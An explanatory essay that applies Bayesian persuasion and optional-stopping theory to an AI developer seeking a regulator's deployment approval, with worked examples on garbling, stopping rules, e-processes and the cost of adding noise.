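# Should an AI developer show a regulator noisy results, full results, or only decide when testing ends? Bayesian persuasion with stopping

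## A developer, a regulator and one approval decision

Bayesian persuasion is a branch of economic theory about influencing a rational decision-maker by choosing, and committing to, the evidence it will see. The persuader picks a test, or a rule for reporting test results, but cannot lie, pay or threaten. The decision-maker knows what the persuader picked and draws the correct conclusion from what it sees. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) gave the theory its standard form in *Bayesian Persuasion*, using the example of a prosecutor who decides which investigation to put before a judge. Economists have since applied it to drug approval and other decisions in which one side produces the evidence and the other decides.

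An AI developer that needs permission to deploy a model is in much the same position as the prosecutor. It runs evaluations (structured tests of what the model can do and tends to do), and a regulator approves or refuses deployment based on the results. The developer can blur the evidence without faking anything, and it can choose when to stop producing it. Urgun and Whitmeyer (2026) proved in *Best Garbling is No Garbling* that, under certain conditions, the developer gains nothing from blurring. This is surprising because in the older one-shot theory the developer can only blur the evidence, and doing so helps it.

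### The approval threshold

Suppose a model is either safe or unsafe, and nobody yet knows which. Before seeing any evidence, the developer and the regulator both give "safe" a probability of 0.5, which is their shared prior. The probability they give to "safe" after seeing the evidence is the posterior.

The developer gains 1 from approval and 0 from refusal, whatever the truth about the model. These payoffs leave out any damage to the developer's reputation. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, make the same simplification for a drug company facing a regulator, and note that liability or reputational losses would add cases to the analysis but keep it tractable.

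The regulator does care about the truth. It gains 1 from approving a safe model, loses 9 from approving an unsafe one, and gets 0 from refusing. At a posterior of $p$, approval is therefore worth

$$p \times 1 - (1-p) \times 9 = 10p - 9,$$

which is positive only when $p$ exceeds 0.9. That number is the approval threshold, the lowest posterior at which the regulator prefers approval to refusal. (At exactly 0.9 it is indifferent, and for now it approves.) In general the threshold equals the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, so a regulator that feared a loss of 99 would want 0.99, and one that feared a loss of 3 would settle for 0.75. The threshold restates, as a probability, how bad the regulator thinks a false approval is, a false approval being the approval of a model that is in fact unsafe.

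With no evidence at all the posterior stays at 0.5, approval is worth −4, and the regulator refuses. The developer has to move it.

### How evidence moves the regulator

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, the probability that the model is safe divided by the probability that it is unsafe. A prior of 0.5 is odds of 1 to 1, and the threshold of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1. The rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) states it in this form, is a single multiplication:

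$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}.$$

The likelihood ratio of a pass is the rate at which safe models pass divided by the rate at which unsafe models pass. If 90% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones pass a test, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 3. It raises the regulator's odds that the model is safe from 1:1 to 3:1, a posterior of 0.75, and the regulator still refuses. A second pass on an independent run triples the odds again, to 9:1, which is exactly the threshold for approval. A failure on the first run would have had a likelihood ratio of 10% to 70%, or 1/7, and lowered the posterior to 0.125.

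These posteriors obey a constraint on which everything else depends. The model passes the first run with probability 0.6 (half of 90% plus half of 30%) and fails with probability 0.4, and

$$0.6 \times 0.75 + 0.4 \times 0.125 = 0.5.$$

For every test, the regulator's average posterior equals its prior. The probability of a pass times the posterior after a pass is the probability that the model is safe and passes, and the same calculation for a failure gives the probability that it is safe and fails. These add up to the probability that the model is safe, which is the prior. Intuitively, a regulator that expected a test to raise its confidence on average should already have been more confident.

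The developer's choice of test affects how much the regulator's belief changes with each possible result, but it cannot make the regulator more optimistic on average. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this is the only restriction, since some test can produce any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior.

### The developer's best test

A developer whose test reveals whether a model is safe gets approval half the time, since half of all models are safe. An honest developer can do better than this, even when the regulator is careful.

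The averaging constraint limits how likely approval can be. The regulator approves only if its posterior is at least 0.9, and its posterior can't fall below 0 when it refuses. If it approves with probability $a$, the average posterior is therefore at least $0.9a$. Since that average is 0.5, $a$ can't exceed 0.5/0.9, or 55.6%. The developer reaches this maximum only if the posterior is exactly 0.9 whenever the regulator approves and exactly 0 whenever it refuses.

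The test that does this passes every safe model and one unsafe model in nine. If 90 out of 180 models are safe, all 90 pass, and so do 10 of the unsafe ones. The regulator knows that 90 of the 100 models that passed are safe, and approves all 100. It also knows that the 80 models that failed are all unsafe. Henry and Ottaviani give the general formula: the highest achievable chance of approval in this setting is the prior divided by the threshold.

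The exact amount of blur matters a good deal, as a comparison of several tests shows. All of those below pass every safe model.

| Share of unsafe models that pass | Posterior after a pass | Chance of approval | Regulator's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the truth comes out) | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 1 in 20 | 0.952 | 52.5% | 0.275 |
| 1 in 9 | 0.9 | 55.6% | 0 |
| 1 in 5 | 0.833 | 0% | 0 |

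Each unsafe model that passes the test gives the developer another approval, but if too many pass, the regulator stops trusting the test and approves nothing. The regulator's payoff falls as more unsafe models pass. At the developer's optimum, the 90 approvals of safe models add 90 to the regulator's payoff and the 10 approvals of unsafe models subtract 90. Its average payoff is therefore 0, the same as if it had refused every model without seeing any test results.

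The gain is larger in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example because the threshold is lower. Their judge thinks a defendant guilty with probability 0.3 and convicts if that probability reaches 0.5. The prosecutor's best investigation secures convictions 60% of the time, twice the rate under full disclosure. Blurring the results multiplies the developer's chance of approval by one over the threshold, so it doubles the chance at a threshold of 0.5, but raises it by only a ninth at 0.9 and about 1% at 0.99. If a regulator is worried enough about false approvals, there is very little room for this kind of persuasion, at least in the one-shot setting.

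The developer gains from testing here because the regulator would otherwise refuse approval, so good results can change the decision and bad results can't make it worse. If the prior were 0.95 instead, the regulator would approve without seeing any results, and the developer would do best not to test.

### Why a rational regulator goes along

The regulator knows that the developer designed the test to win approvals, but it doesn't need to discount a pass any further for that reason. The false-pass rate of one in nine is public, and the posterior of 0.9 already accounts for it. The developer's motive adds no further information, on the assumption that the developer knew no more about the model than the regulator did when the test was chosen. If the developer had private doubts, its choice of a lenient test would itself be evidence against the model, and the regulator would be right to lower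 its posterior.

A regulator that decides only after seeing the evidence can't credibly threaten to withhold approval until the developer runs a test that reveals the truth. Such a test would be worth 0.5 to the regulator instead of 0, but when a model is at 0.91, the regulator would rather approve it than hold out.

When the regulator's belief that the model is safe is exactly 0.9, it is indifferent, and the calculation assumes it approves. This follows Kamenica and Gentzkow, who assume that an indifferent decision-maker does what the persuader prefers. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024), in *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, show that the result usually doesn't depend on this assumption. Their condition, for settings with finitely many states and actions, is that every action the decision-maker might take is its single best action at some belief. The regulator meets it, since refusal is strictly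 better below 0.9 and approval is strictly better above. A developer worried about ties can pass one unsafe model in ten instead of one in nine. The posterior after a pass is then 0.909, so the regulator strictly prefers to approve, and the chance of approval falls only from 55.6% to 55%. The developer can get as close to 55.6% as it likes by passing a share of unsafe models just below one in nine.

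The condition can fail, as in an example from Lipnowski and colleagues. A judge considers two sentences for a guilty defendant equally good, but the prosecutor considers one of them worse than an acquittal. If the judge breaks ties against the prosecutor, the prosecutor does best by revealing nothing. This problem does not arise when a regulator can only approve or refuse.

### Commitment

All of this assumes that the developer sticks to the test it announced. Commitment is the ability to bind oneself in advance to a test, a reporting rule or an approval standard. Without it, the developer could rewrite results, and would report a pass whenever an unsafe model failed. The regulator would foresee this, so a reported pass would carry no information and the posterior would stay at 0.5. The developer's chance of approval would then fall from 55.6% to zero.

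Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, separate three assumptions that "commitment" usually combines: the regulator knows which tests the developer ran, the developer discloses every result, and the developer cannot fabricate results. They keep only the ban on fabrication and find that, under fairly general conditions, a persuader can still do as well as with full commitment. Forging evidence is therefore a different kind of problem from selecting it, though a regulator may reasonably object to both.

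Some institutions already require testers to commit to a design. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of drug trials, whose sponsors must submit the design to the US Food and Drug Administration before gathering any data, and where departing from the design invalidates the study. They also observe that a developer doesn't need to promise to stop after its best one-shot test, because it has no reason to continue. At a posterior of 0 no further evidence can help, and at 0.9 the developer already has approval, which more evidence could only put at risk.

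### Garbling and full transparency

Even a developer with a test that reveals the truth could produce the one-in-nine results. It would report "pass" for every safe model, and for each unsafe model it would report "pass" with probability one in nine and "fail" otherwise. Passing on evidence with information removed is called garbling. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that choosing a test amounts to choosing how much to garble the most informative test available. "Safe" and "unsafe" then stand for the verdict of the best evaluation anyone can run, which for a new AI model may fall some way short of the truth.

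A garbled report can never be worth more to the regulator than the original, because a regulator with the original could garble it itself. Adding random noise is one way to garble a report. Urgun and Whitmeyer also count silence, delayed announcements, releasing results in batches, and reporting coarse labels instead of scores. A developer may combine these methods, several of which make sense only when evidence arrives over time.

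The opposite policy is full transparency, under which the developer shows the regulator every piece of evidence as it arrives. The regulator's posterior then matches the developer's at every moment. In Urgun and Whitmeyer's setting the evidence is a noisy stream, so after any finite amount of testing the posterior still lies strictly between 0 and 1, and neither of them knows the truth for certain. Full transparency therefore differs from the truth-revealing test in the table, which removes all uncertainty at once.

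### What the one-shot theory leaves out

In the one-shot theory, the developer can choose any test and gets the result immediately, for free. Real evaluations take weeks, and Urgun and Whitmeyer center their account on the fact that changing beliefs takes time and delay hurts the persuader. A developer waiting for approval pays for staff and computing while the model earns no revenue.

When testing takes place over time, the developer must also decide when to stop, a choice that the one-shot theory leaves out. Suppose the developer uses the earlier test with a likelihood ratio of 3 and publishes every result in full. After one pass the posterior is 0.75, and the regulator would refuse. The developer can stop there without approval or pay for another run. A second pass would bring approval, and the developer would stop. A failure would lower the posterior to 0.3, and the developer would then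 have to decide whether trying to reach the 0.9 needed for approval was worth the cost of more tests.

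## Persuading by choosing when to stop

A developer can win approval for more models than are safe by deciding after each result whether to run another test, even if it publishes every result as it arrives.

Suppose safe models pass a test three times out of four and unsafe models pass it once out of four. Each pass triples the odds that the model is safe and each failure divides them by three, so the posterior depends only on how far passes are ahead of failures. Starting from odds of 1 to 1, the developer reaches the threshold of 9 to 1 as soon as passes lead by two, and it then stops testing and applies for approval. If failures take the lead, it keeps testing, since later passes can still bring the odds up to the threshold. The developer's only influence is its choice of when to stop, which the regulator fully observes.

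### Evidence as a drifting random walk

Urgun and Whitmeyer replace separate tests with a continuous stream of evidence, as Henry and Ottaviani did before them. Think of a running total score, $X_t$, that rises at an average rate of $\mu_h$ if the model is safe and at a lower rate, $\mu_\ell$, if it is unsafe. Random noise of size $\sigma$ pushes the total up and down along the way:

$$dX_t = \mu\,dt + \sigma\,dB_t.$$

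Here $\mu$ is the true one of the two rates, and $B_t$ is Brownian motion, the limit of a random walk whose steps become very small and very frequent. The drift grows in proportion to time, while the noise grows only in proportion to the square root of time, so the difference between a safe model and an unsafe one is hidden by noise over an hour but shows over a year. The signal-to-noise ratio, $\kappa = (\mu_h - \mu_\ell)/\sigma$, measures how quickly the difference shows.

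If the regulator sees the whole stream, its posterior $p_t$ follows from Bayes' rule in odds form. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Write $L_t$ for the log-odds at time $t$, that is, the logarithm of $p_t/(1-p_t)$, and $m$ for the rate halfway between $\mu_h$ and $\mu_\ell$. Then

$$L_t = L_0 + \frac{\kappa}{\sigma}\,(X_t - m\,t).$$

The bracket compares the actual score at time $t$ with the average score that an imaginary model exactly halfway between safe and unsafe would have by then. The posterior rises if the actual score is above that average and falls if it is below.

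Suppose safe models gain one point a week on average, unsafe models gain none, and $\sigma$ is 1. With a prior of 0.5, the log-odds are $X_t - t/2$. The threshold of 9 to 1 is about 2.2 in log-odds, so the developer needs 2.7 points after one week, 4.2 after four and 7.2 after ten. The required score rises by half a point a week because a week without good results is evidence that the model is unsafe.

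### The chance of approval

Let $P$ be the approval threshold and $a$ the quitting belief, the low posterior at which the developer gives up seeking approval. The developer tests until the posterior reaches $P$ or $a$. The posterior moves continuously, so it can't jump past either value and is exactly $P$ or $a$ when testing ends.

A stopping rule applied to a stream of evidence amounts to one large test, and the average posterior after any test equals the prior. If $h$ is the probability of reaching $P$ first, then

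$$hP + (1-h)a = p_0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad h = \frac{p_0 - a}{P - a}.$$

Brocas and Carrillo (2005), in *A Theory of Influence*, derived the same formula for a sequence of small tests, and also worked out the chances separately for each state of the world. A safe model gets approval with probability $hP/p_0$, and an unsafe one with probability $h(1-P)/(1-p_0)$. With a prior of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.9, this gives:

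| Quitting belief | Chance of approval | Share of safe models approved | Share of unsafe models approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 33.3% | 60% | 6.7% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 0.02 | 54.5% | 98.2% | 10.9% |
| Near 0 | 55.6% | Nearly 100% | 11.1% |

The bottom row matches the best one-shot test, which passes every safe model and one in nine unsafe models. A developer that quits at 0.1 does no better than if it had revealed the truth, because it abandons one safe model for every unsafe one it gets approved. A developer that quits earlier does worse.

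Most of what the developer gains by testing for longer before quitting comes from safe models whose early results were bad. Lowering the quitting belief from 0.1 to 0.02 wins approval for another 8.2% of safe models but only another 0.9% of unsafe ones. Almost all the false approvals arise because the developer stops at 0.9 and skips further tests that would have exposed some of the unsafe models.

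The signal-to-noise ratio doesn't appear in the formula. Brocas and Carrillo explain that a more informative test is more likely to point the right way, but when it points the wrong way it moves the posterior further, and the two effects cancel exactly. Better tests bring the decision sooner without changing the chance of approval for given stopping points. They still matter to a developer who wants to avoid delay, because the posterior moves slowly near zero. At 0.02 its random movements are about a thirteenth as large as at 0.5, so most developers wouldn't wait for it to recover from there.

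### Influence through ignorance

*Influence through ignorance* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2007) models a "leader" who can produce public evidence for free and a second person who makes the decision. Its examples include a committee chair who decides when to end the discussion and call a vote, and a newspaper that decides whether to keep its reporters in a country. Neither needs to conceal or distort anything. When the chair calls the vote, the chair knows no more than anyone else in the room about what another hour of discussion would have brought out.

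Stopping tests differs from withholding results because neither the developer nor the regulator knows what the next test would have shown. If a developer withholds a result, the regulator can infer that it was probably bad. The regulator can't infer this about a test that was never run, so it may want another test but has no reason to mark the model down for the lack of one.

The size of the effect depends on the regulator's other options. Suppose the regulator could also grant a restricted release, which it prefers to refusal at any posterior above 0.3, and which the developer values at half of full approval. When the posterior falls to 0.3, further testing would give the developer a one-in-three chance of full approval (0.3/0.9). The restricted release is worth more to the developer than that chance, so it stops testing. Under Brocas and Carrillo's general condition, the leader (here, the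 developer) accepts the middle option if its value relative to the best option exceeds the ratio of the two thresholds (here, 0.3/0.9). With this extra option, the regulator can therefore end up with less evidence than if it could only approve or refuse.

A regulator that can investigate for itself gets more evidence from the developer. Brocas and Carrillo let the decision-maker learn the truth at a cost, and the same reasoning applies here. Suppose a decisive investigation costs the regulator 0.45, where approving a safe model gains it 1. At a posterior of 0.9, approval is worth 0 and an investigation is worth 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45, so the regulator investigates. It approves on the developer's evidence alone only if the posterior is at least 0.95. The developer therefore does best to keep testing until 0.95, which cuts its highest possible chance of approval from 55.6% to 52.6%, and the regulator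 never has to investigate. As the cost of investigating falls toward zero, the developer's advantage over revealing the truth disappears. Rival sources of evidence have a similar effect. A news release from USC, the researchers' university, reports that competition between outlets reduces this kind of influence and can remove it.

### Stopping in place of a designed test

The match between the bottom row of the table and the best one-shot test is a general result. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, a drug company decides at every moment whether to continue its research, apply for approval or abandon the project. It can't design the test or commit to a plan. They prove that as the cost of research and the company's impatience both shrink to zero, its expected payoff converges to what it would get if it could design the best test and commit to it in advance.

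The company doesn't need to commit to its plan because it never wants to depart from it. Once the belief reaches 0.9, the company has no reason to keep testing, as with the best one-shot test. Between the quitting belief and 0.9, the regulator would refuse approval, so the company does better to continue. The model still includes one form of commitment, since the company may apply only once. A regulator that could send it back for more research would wait for a posterior above 0.9.

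*The Wald Problem and the Relation of Sequential Sampling and Ex-Ante Information* (Morris and Strack, 2019) shows that, with two states of the world and a Brownian stream of evidence, a developer who chooses only when to stop testing can produce any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow's persuader has the same freedom in choosing a test. Suppose the prior is 0.5 and the developer wants the posterior to end at 0.3 half the time, and at 0.5 and 0.9 a quarter of the time each. It could test until the posterior reached 0.3 or 0.7, stop if it was 0.3, and otherwise continue until it reached 0.5 or 0.9.

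One exception is that the developer can come as close as it likes to the one-in-nine test but can't exactly reproduce it, because a posterior of exactly 0 or 1 would take endless testing. The two-state assumption matters more, because Morris and Strack find that with three or more states, stopping can no longer produce every distribution. If a regulator distinguished several kinds of unsafe model, there might be a designed test that no stopping rule could reproduce.

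### Whether stopping when ahead is cheating

Many scientists regard it as misconduct to collect data until the result looks good and then stop. Whether this misleads readers depends on how they interpret the results.

Suppose the regulator receives only a record of two passes from the test that safe models pass three times in four. One developer had planned exactly two runs, and another had planned to continue until passes outnumbered failures by two. Under either plan, a safe model produces this record with probability 9/16 and an unsafe one with probability 1/16, so the likelihood ratio is 9. The second developer stopped because of its rule, but the rule requires stopping after two passes whether the model is safe or not. Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2015) explain in *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* that, in general, the stopping rule multiplies the likelihood by the same constant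 under both hypotheses, so the constant cancels in the ratio.

*Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) proves this for a wide class of statistical models, along with a property that a regulator might find more reassuring. Among all the cases in which testing stopped at odds of 9 to 1, nine in ten of the AI models were safe, whatever stopping rule the developers used. The table above bears this out, since 90% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones get through when the quitting belief is 0.1.

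Things go wrong when the regulator uses a conventional significance test. Such a test asks how often an unsafe model would produce results at least as good as these by luck, and rejects the idea that the model is unsafe if the answer is under 5%. The 5% is correct only if the developer looks at the data once, at a time it fixed in advance. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how often a repeated 5% test finds a difference between two treatments that are in fact equally good:

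| Number of looks at the data | False positives |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

These figures count differences in either direction. A developer that wanted only a favorable difference would find one about half as often with few looks at the data, but it too would always find one if it kept testing long enough.

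The earlier example, in which unsafe models gain no points on average, shows why. To pass a one-sided 5% test after $t$ weeks, a model needs a score of about $1.6\sqrt{t}$ points. The range over which an unsafe model's score varies also grows in proportion to $\sqrt{t}$, so the score eventually crosses that threshold. The Bayesian regulator requires $2.2 + t/2$ points, which after 100 weeks is 52 points, compared with 16 for the significance test. The longer the developer keeps testing, the further an unsafe model falls below the regulator's threshold on average.

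The abuse Pocock described was common. Of 40 cancer trials whose investigators answered his survey, 33 had analyzed results while the trial was running, and most had no agreed rule for when to stop. To keep the overall error rate at 5%, he proposed a stricter test at each look, with a significance level of 1.58% for five looks and about 1% for ten. In a lymphoma trial he used as an example, the fifth and last analysis reached the ordinary 5% level but missed the stricter one, so he called the apparent advantage of one drug combination "interesting but inconclusive". James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* credits McPherson with nearly identical figures four years earlier. The correction works only if the investigators fix the number of looks beforehand, which a developer free to stop whenever it likes has not done.

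### The limit on false approvals

The Bayesian regulator has a guarantee that doesn't depend on the number of looks. Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 1, and the developer may test for as long as it likes and stop whenever it likes. Among the models that reach odds of 9 to 1, safe ones outnumber unsafe ones by nine to one. Safe and unsafe models were equally common at the start, so

$$\Pr(\text{reach 9:1} \mid \text{unsafe}) = \tfrac{1}{9}\,\Pr(\text{reach 9:1} \mid \text{safe}) \le \tfrac{1}{9},$$

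because no probability exceeds 1. (If a result can carry the odds past 9 to 1, the chance for an unsafe model is lower still.) A developer with unlimited time and money can't push more than one unsafe model in nine over the threshold by choosing when to stop. The best one-shot test gets exactly that share through, so the freedom to stop gives the developer no more than the freedom to blur did.

The limit depends on the prior. If the regulator began with a 0.8 probability that the model was safe, or odds of 4 to 1, the evidence would only need a likelihood ratio of 2.25 to reach the threshold, and up to four in nine unsafe models could be approved. One approved model in ten would still be unsafe, because fewer models would be unsafe to begin with.

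The guarantee also requires the regulator to be right about how unsafe models perform on the test. If the regulator is moderately wrong, letting the developer choose when to stop can make approval of an unsafe model certain. In the earlier example, unsafe models pass one time in four and the developer needs passes to lead failures by two, so an unsafe model has a 1/9 chance of ever getting far enough ahead. If the regulator didn't anticipate an unsafe model that passes two times in five, that model's chance is 4/9. One that passes half the time is certain to succeed eventually if the developer keeps testing, but would succeed only one time in four if the developer were limited to two runs.

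De Heide and Grünwald make a related objection in *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017). They observe that most Bayesians use default or convenient priors that they wouldn't necessarily bet on. They argue that only someone whose prior adequately represents their beliefs about every relevant quantity can claim to be fully immune to optional stopping. Hendriksen and colleagues show that when "unsafe" covers many kinds of model, the limit on false positives holds on average over those kinds, weighted by the prior, but may fail for any particular one. They consider this average guarantee inadequate when the stakes are high.

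### Tests that stay valid whenever the developer stops

Statisticians have developed tests that keep their error rate under any stopping rule and don't require a prior probability that the model is safe. Patra and Jha (2026) explain them through betting in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*. A skeptic starts with one unit of money and bets against the hypothesis being tested, in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. In that case, the chance of ever turning one unit into 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter when the skeptic stops playing.

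Here the hypothesis is that the model is unsafe, and the skeptic's money is the likelihood ratio. Each pass triples the money and each failure divides it by three. If unsafe models pass a quarter of the time, the average multiplier is $\tfrac14 \times 3 + \tfrac34 \times \tfrac13 = 1$, so the game is fair. A regulator that wants a false-approval rate of at most 5% can approve when the money reaches 20.

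The skeptic's running wealth is called an e-process, meaning that it never goes negative and that, if the hypothesis is true, its average value is at most 1 at every possible stopping time. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is therefore at most $\alpha$, a result known as Ville's inequality. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) applies it to deployed machine-learning systems, which produce predictions continuously, so their monitors have no natural moment to stop and run a conventional test.

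In a simulation by Patra and Jha with 100 looks at the data, stopping at the first significant result produced false positives in 37.6% of studies, close to Pocock's figure, while an e-process produced them in 2.2%. But at any sample size fixed in advance, an e-process can't detect a real effect better than the best test designed for that size, and it usually does worse.

An e-process can also protect against an unsafe model the regulator didn't anticipate, if the regulator sets the terms of the bet for the worst case. Suppose it fears that an unsafe model might pass as often as half the time. It can multiply the skeptic's money by 1.5 after a pass and by 0.5 after a failure. The game is then fair if the model passes half the time and unfavorable to the skeptic if it passes less often, so the guarantee holds for every model that passes at most half the time. The developer now needs six straight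 passes to reach a ratio of 9, instead of two. A regulator that knows little about how unsafe models behave has to ask for more evidence, which seems reasonable in exchange for letting the developer decide when to stop.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, use e-processes to look for failure modes in AI systems. They define a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a given share of use and on which performance falls below a target. The auditor may choose each test case based on earlier results and stop at any point. In one experiment, they audited a language-model system that extracts facts about patients' housing, substance use and other circumstances from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in its worst category. Their adaptive auditor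 learned to concentrate on the weak categories. In a simulated experiment, an auditor that was told in advance where the weakness lay could establish it with 15 to 25 cases.

Showing that a system is sound turned out to be much harder. Auditors that followed a sampling plan fixed in advance often missed the weakness and passed the system. Zhou and colleagues point out that such a pass is statistically correct, since the system did pass that particular audit, but that people may mistake it for evidence of general robustness. They also prove that no valid procedure can reliably declare a pass before the auditor has used up the budget it set for finding a failure. A lead of two passes can be enough for a verdict when every run tests for the same weakness. If the weakness may lie in inputs nobody has tried, a developer that stops after a few good results has shown much less, even if the error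 rate is controlled.

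## Why added noise does not help the developer

When testing is free, the developer can raise its chance of approval to 55.6% either by adding noise to its results or by publishing them in full and choosing when to stop testing. When testing costs money, publishing in full and stopping at the right moment is better, because the developer pays only for evidence the regulator uses. If it adds noise, it also pays for evidence it discards.

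Adding independent noise hurts the developer even in a test of fixed length. Suppose the signal-to-noise ratio κ is 1 with time measured in months, so after one month the average scores of safe and unsafe models differ by one standard deviation of the noise. If the developer tests for exactly four months and publishes everything, the posterior has a 24% chance of ending at 0.9 or higher. If it adds independent noise as large as the noise already in the evidence, that chance falls to 11%, because weaker evidence leaves the posterior closer to 0.5.

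The best one-shot test blurs results more selectively, changing only those of some unsafe models. A developer that can choose when to stop has no use for selective blurring either, though the reason is less obvious.

### The developer's problem

In Urgun and Whitmeyer's model, the developer gains 1 if the regulator approves and pays a cost $c(\tau)$ that depends on the time $\tau$ at which testing ends. Write $p_t$ for the developer's posterior at time $t$ and $q_t$ for the regulator's. With an approval threshold of $P$, the developer's expected payoff is

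$$\Pr(q_\tau \ge P) - \mathbb{E}[c(\tau)].$$

The two can differ if the developer garbles its reports, and only the regulator's posterior decides the outcome.

The cost of delay increases with time and is convex, meaning that each extra month costs at least as much as the one before. This includes a constant monthly cost and a monthly cost that rises as a competitor's release gets closer.

The developer chooses both what to report and when to stop. Assumption 2.1 in the paper's September 2026 revision limits the reports in two ways. The developer can't see future evidence, and it has no private evidence about whether the model is safe beyond the stream of test results. It may add random noise, but the noise can't depend on whether the model is actually safe.

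The proof needs these limits because it compares every report with the time the stream would take to move beliefs as far. That comparison would fail if the developer already had the result of a decisive internal test, because publishing it on the first day could move the regulator's beliefs further than months of the stream would.

### How much testing a posterior takes

The average time a transparent developer spends testing depends only on the posteriors at which it stops. The log-odds from the previous section rise by an average of $\kappa^2/2$ a month if the model is safe and fall at the same rate if it is unsafe. The average testing time is therefore the average distance the log-odds move toward the truth, divided by $\kappa^2/2$.

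Suppose testing starts at a posterior of 0.5, where the log-odds are 0, and stops at a posterior of $p$. With probability $p$ the model is safe, and the log-odds have moved toward the truth by $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. With probability $1-p$ it is unsafe, and they have moved away from the truth by the same amount. The average movement toward the truth is therefore $(2p-1)\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Averaging over all the places where testing might stop, and subtracting the value at the start, gives

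$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] = \frac{2}{\kappa^2}\left(\mathbb{E}\left[(2p_\tau-1)\ln\frac{p_\tau}{1-p_\tau}\right] - (2p_0-1)\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\right).$$

The formula comes from Morris and Strack, who showed that the cost of producing any distribution of posteriors by choosing when to stop equals the expected change in the log-likelihood ratio.

With a prior of 0.5 the last term is zero, so each final posterior has a price in months of testing. When κ is 1, a posterior of 0.5 costs nothing, 0.9 costs 3.5 months, 0.99 costs 9.0 and 0.999 costs 13.8. Prices are symmetric, so 0.1 costs as much as 0.9, and they grow without limit toward 0 and 1. The average price of the final posteriors equals the average testing time. (The price of 0.9 isn't the average length of the tests that end at 0.9. Only the overall averages match.)

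### Why blurring wastes time

A noisy report leaves the regulator unsure which of several posteriors the developer holds. The regulator's posterior is the average of those posteriors, weighted by how likely each is given the report.

Suppose the developer's posterior is either 0.85 or 0.95, equally often, whenever it seeks approval, and it reports only "pass". The regulator's posterior after a pass is 0.9, so it approves. It would refuse if it knew the posterior was 0.85, so blurring the results gains the developer some approvals. The best one-shot test works the same way, mixing weaker cases with stronger ones until the average just reaches the threshold.

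But a developer that can choose when to stop can produce a posterior of 0.9 faster by stopping there. Reaching 0.85 takes 2.4 months and reaching 0.95 takes 5.3, which averages 3.9. Reaching 0.9 takes 3.5. The developer would have wasted about a third of a month, on average, learning whether the posterior was 0.85 or 0.95 and then hiding the answer.

The same reasoning covers every garbling, because the price curve is convex. The average price of several posteriors is never less than the price of their average. The developer's own posteriors cost exactly the time it spent testing, and the regulator's posteriors are averages of the developer's, so they can't be worth more:

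$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] \;\ge\; \frac{2}{\kappa^2}\left(\mathbb{E}\left[(2q_\tau-1)\ln\frac{q_\tau}{1-q_\tau}\right] - (2p_0-1)\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\right).$$

This is Proposition 3.2 in the revised paper. The two sides of the inequality are equal under full transparency, so no reporting policy can give the regulator a given spread of posteriors in less time, on average, than publishing everything.

A developer can also get every outcome it might want without adding noise, because with two states it can produce the same final posteriors just by choosing when to stop testing. If every month of testing costs the same, adding noise does not help the developer, because its costs depend only on the average duration of testing, which transparency minimizes for any set of final posteriors.

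### The price of noise in the running example

Suppose each month of testing costs the developer 0.02, or 2% of what approval is worth to it. The developer stops testing if the belief reaches 0.9, so it only has to choose $a$, the belief at which it quits. Its chance of approval is $(0.5-a)/(0.9-a)$, as before, and the formula gives the average testing time.

The developer does best to quit when the belief falls to about 0.04. It then wins approval 53.5% of the time and tests for 4.6 months on average. If it waited until the belief fell to 0.02, its chance of approval would rise by one percentage point, which would add 0.010 to its expected payoff, but testing would take another 0.7 months on average, which would subtract 0.014.

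If a month of testing costs 0.1, the developer gives up much sooner. The table shows the developer's best choice at each cost, with full transparency and with added noise as large as the noise already in the evidence. The payoff is the chance of approval minus the average cost of testing.

| Monthly cost | Reports | Quitting belief | Chance of approval | Average testing time | Developer's payoff |
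|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Everything | 0.04 | 53.5% | 4.6 months | 0.443 |
| 0.02 | Noise added | 0.08 | 51.0% | 7.5 months | 0.360 |
| 0.1 | Everything | 0.22 | 41.2% | 2.3 months | 0.184 |
| 0.1 | Noise added | 0.40 | 20.0% | 1.7 months | 0.033 |

Noise of this size doubles the variance of the stream and so halves $\kappa^2$. Since the formula divides by $\kappa^2$, reaching the same posteriors takes twice as long. If the developer kept its quitting belief at 0.04 and its monthly cost were 0.02, the noisy test would last 9.2 months on average. The developer does a little better by quitting earlier, at 0.08, but it can't recover most of the loss.

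At the higher cost, the noisy test is shorter because the developer abandons most models after only slightly discouraging results. Noise can even make testing not worth starting. A developer that publishes everything starts testing only if a month costs less than about 0.28, and the limit is half that for one that adds noise, so at 0.2 a month only the first would test.

### When later months cost more

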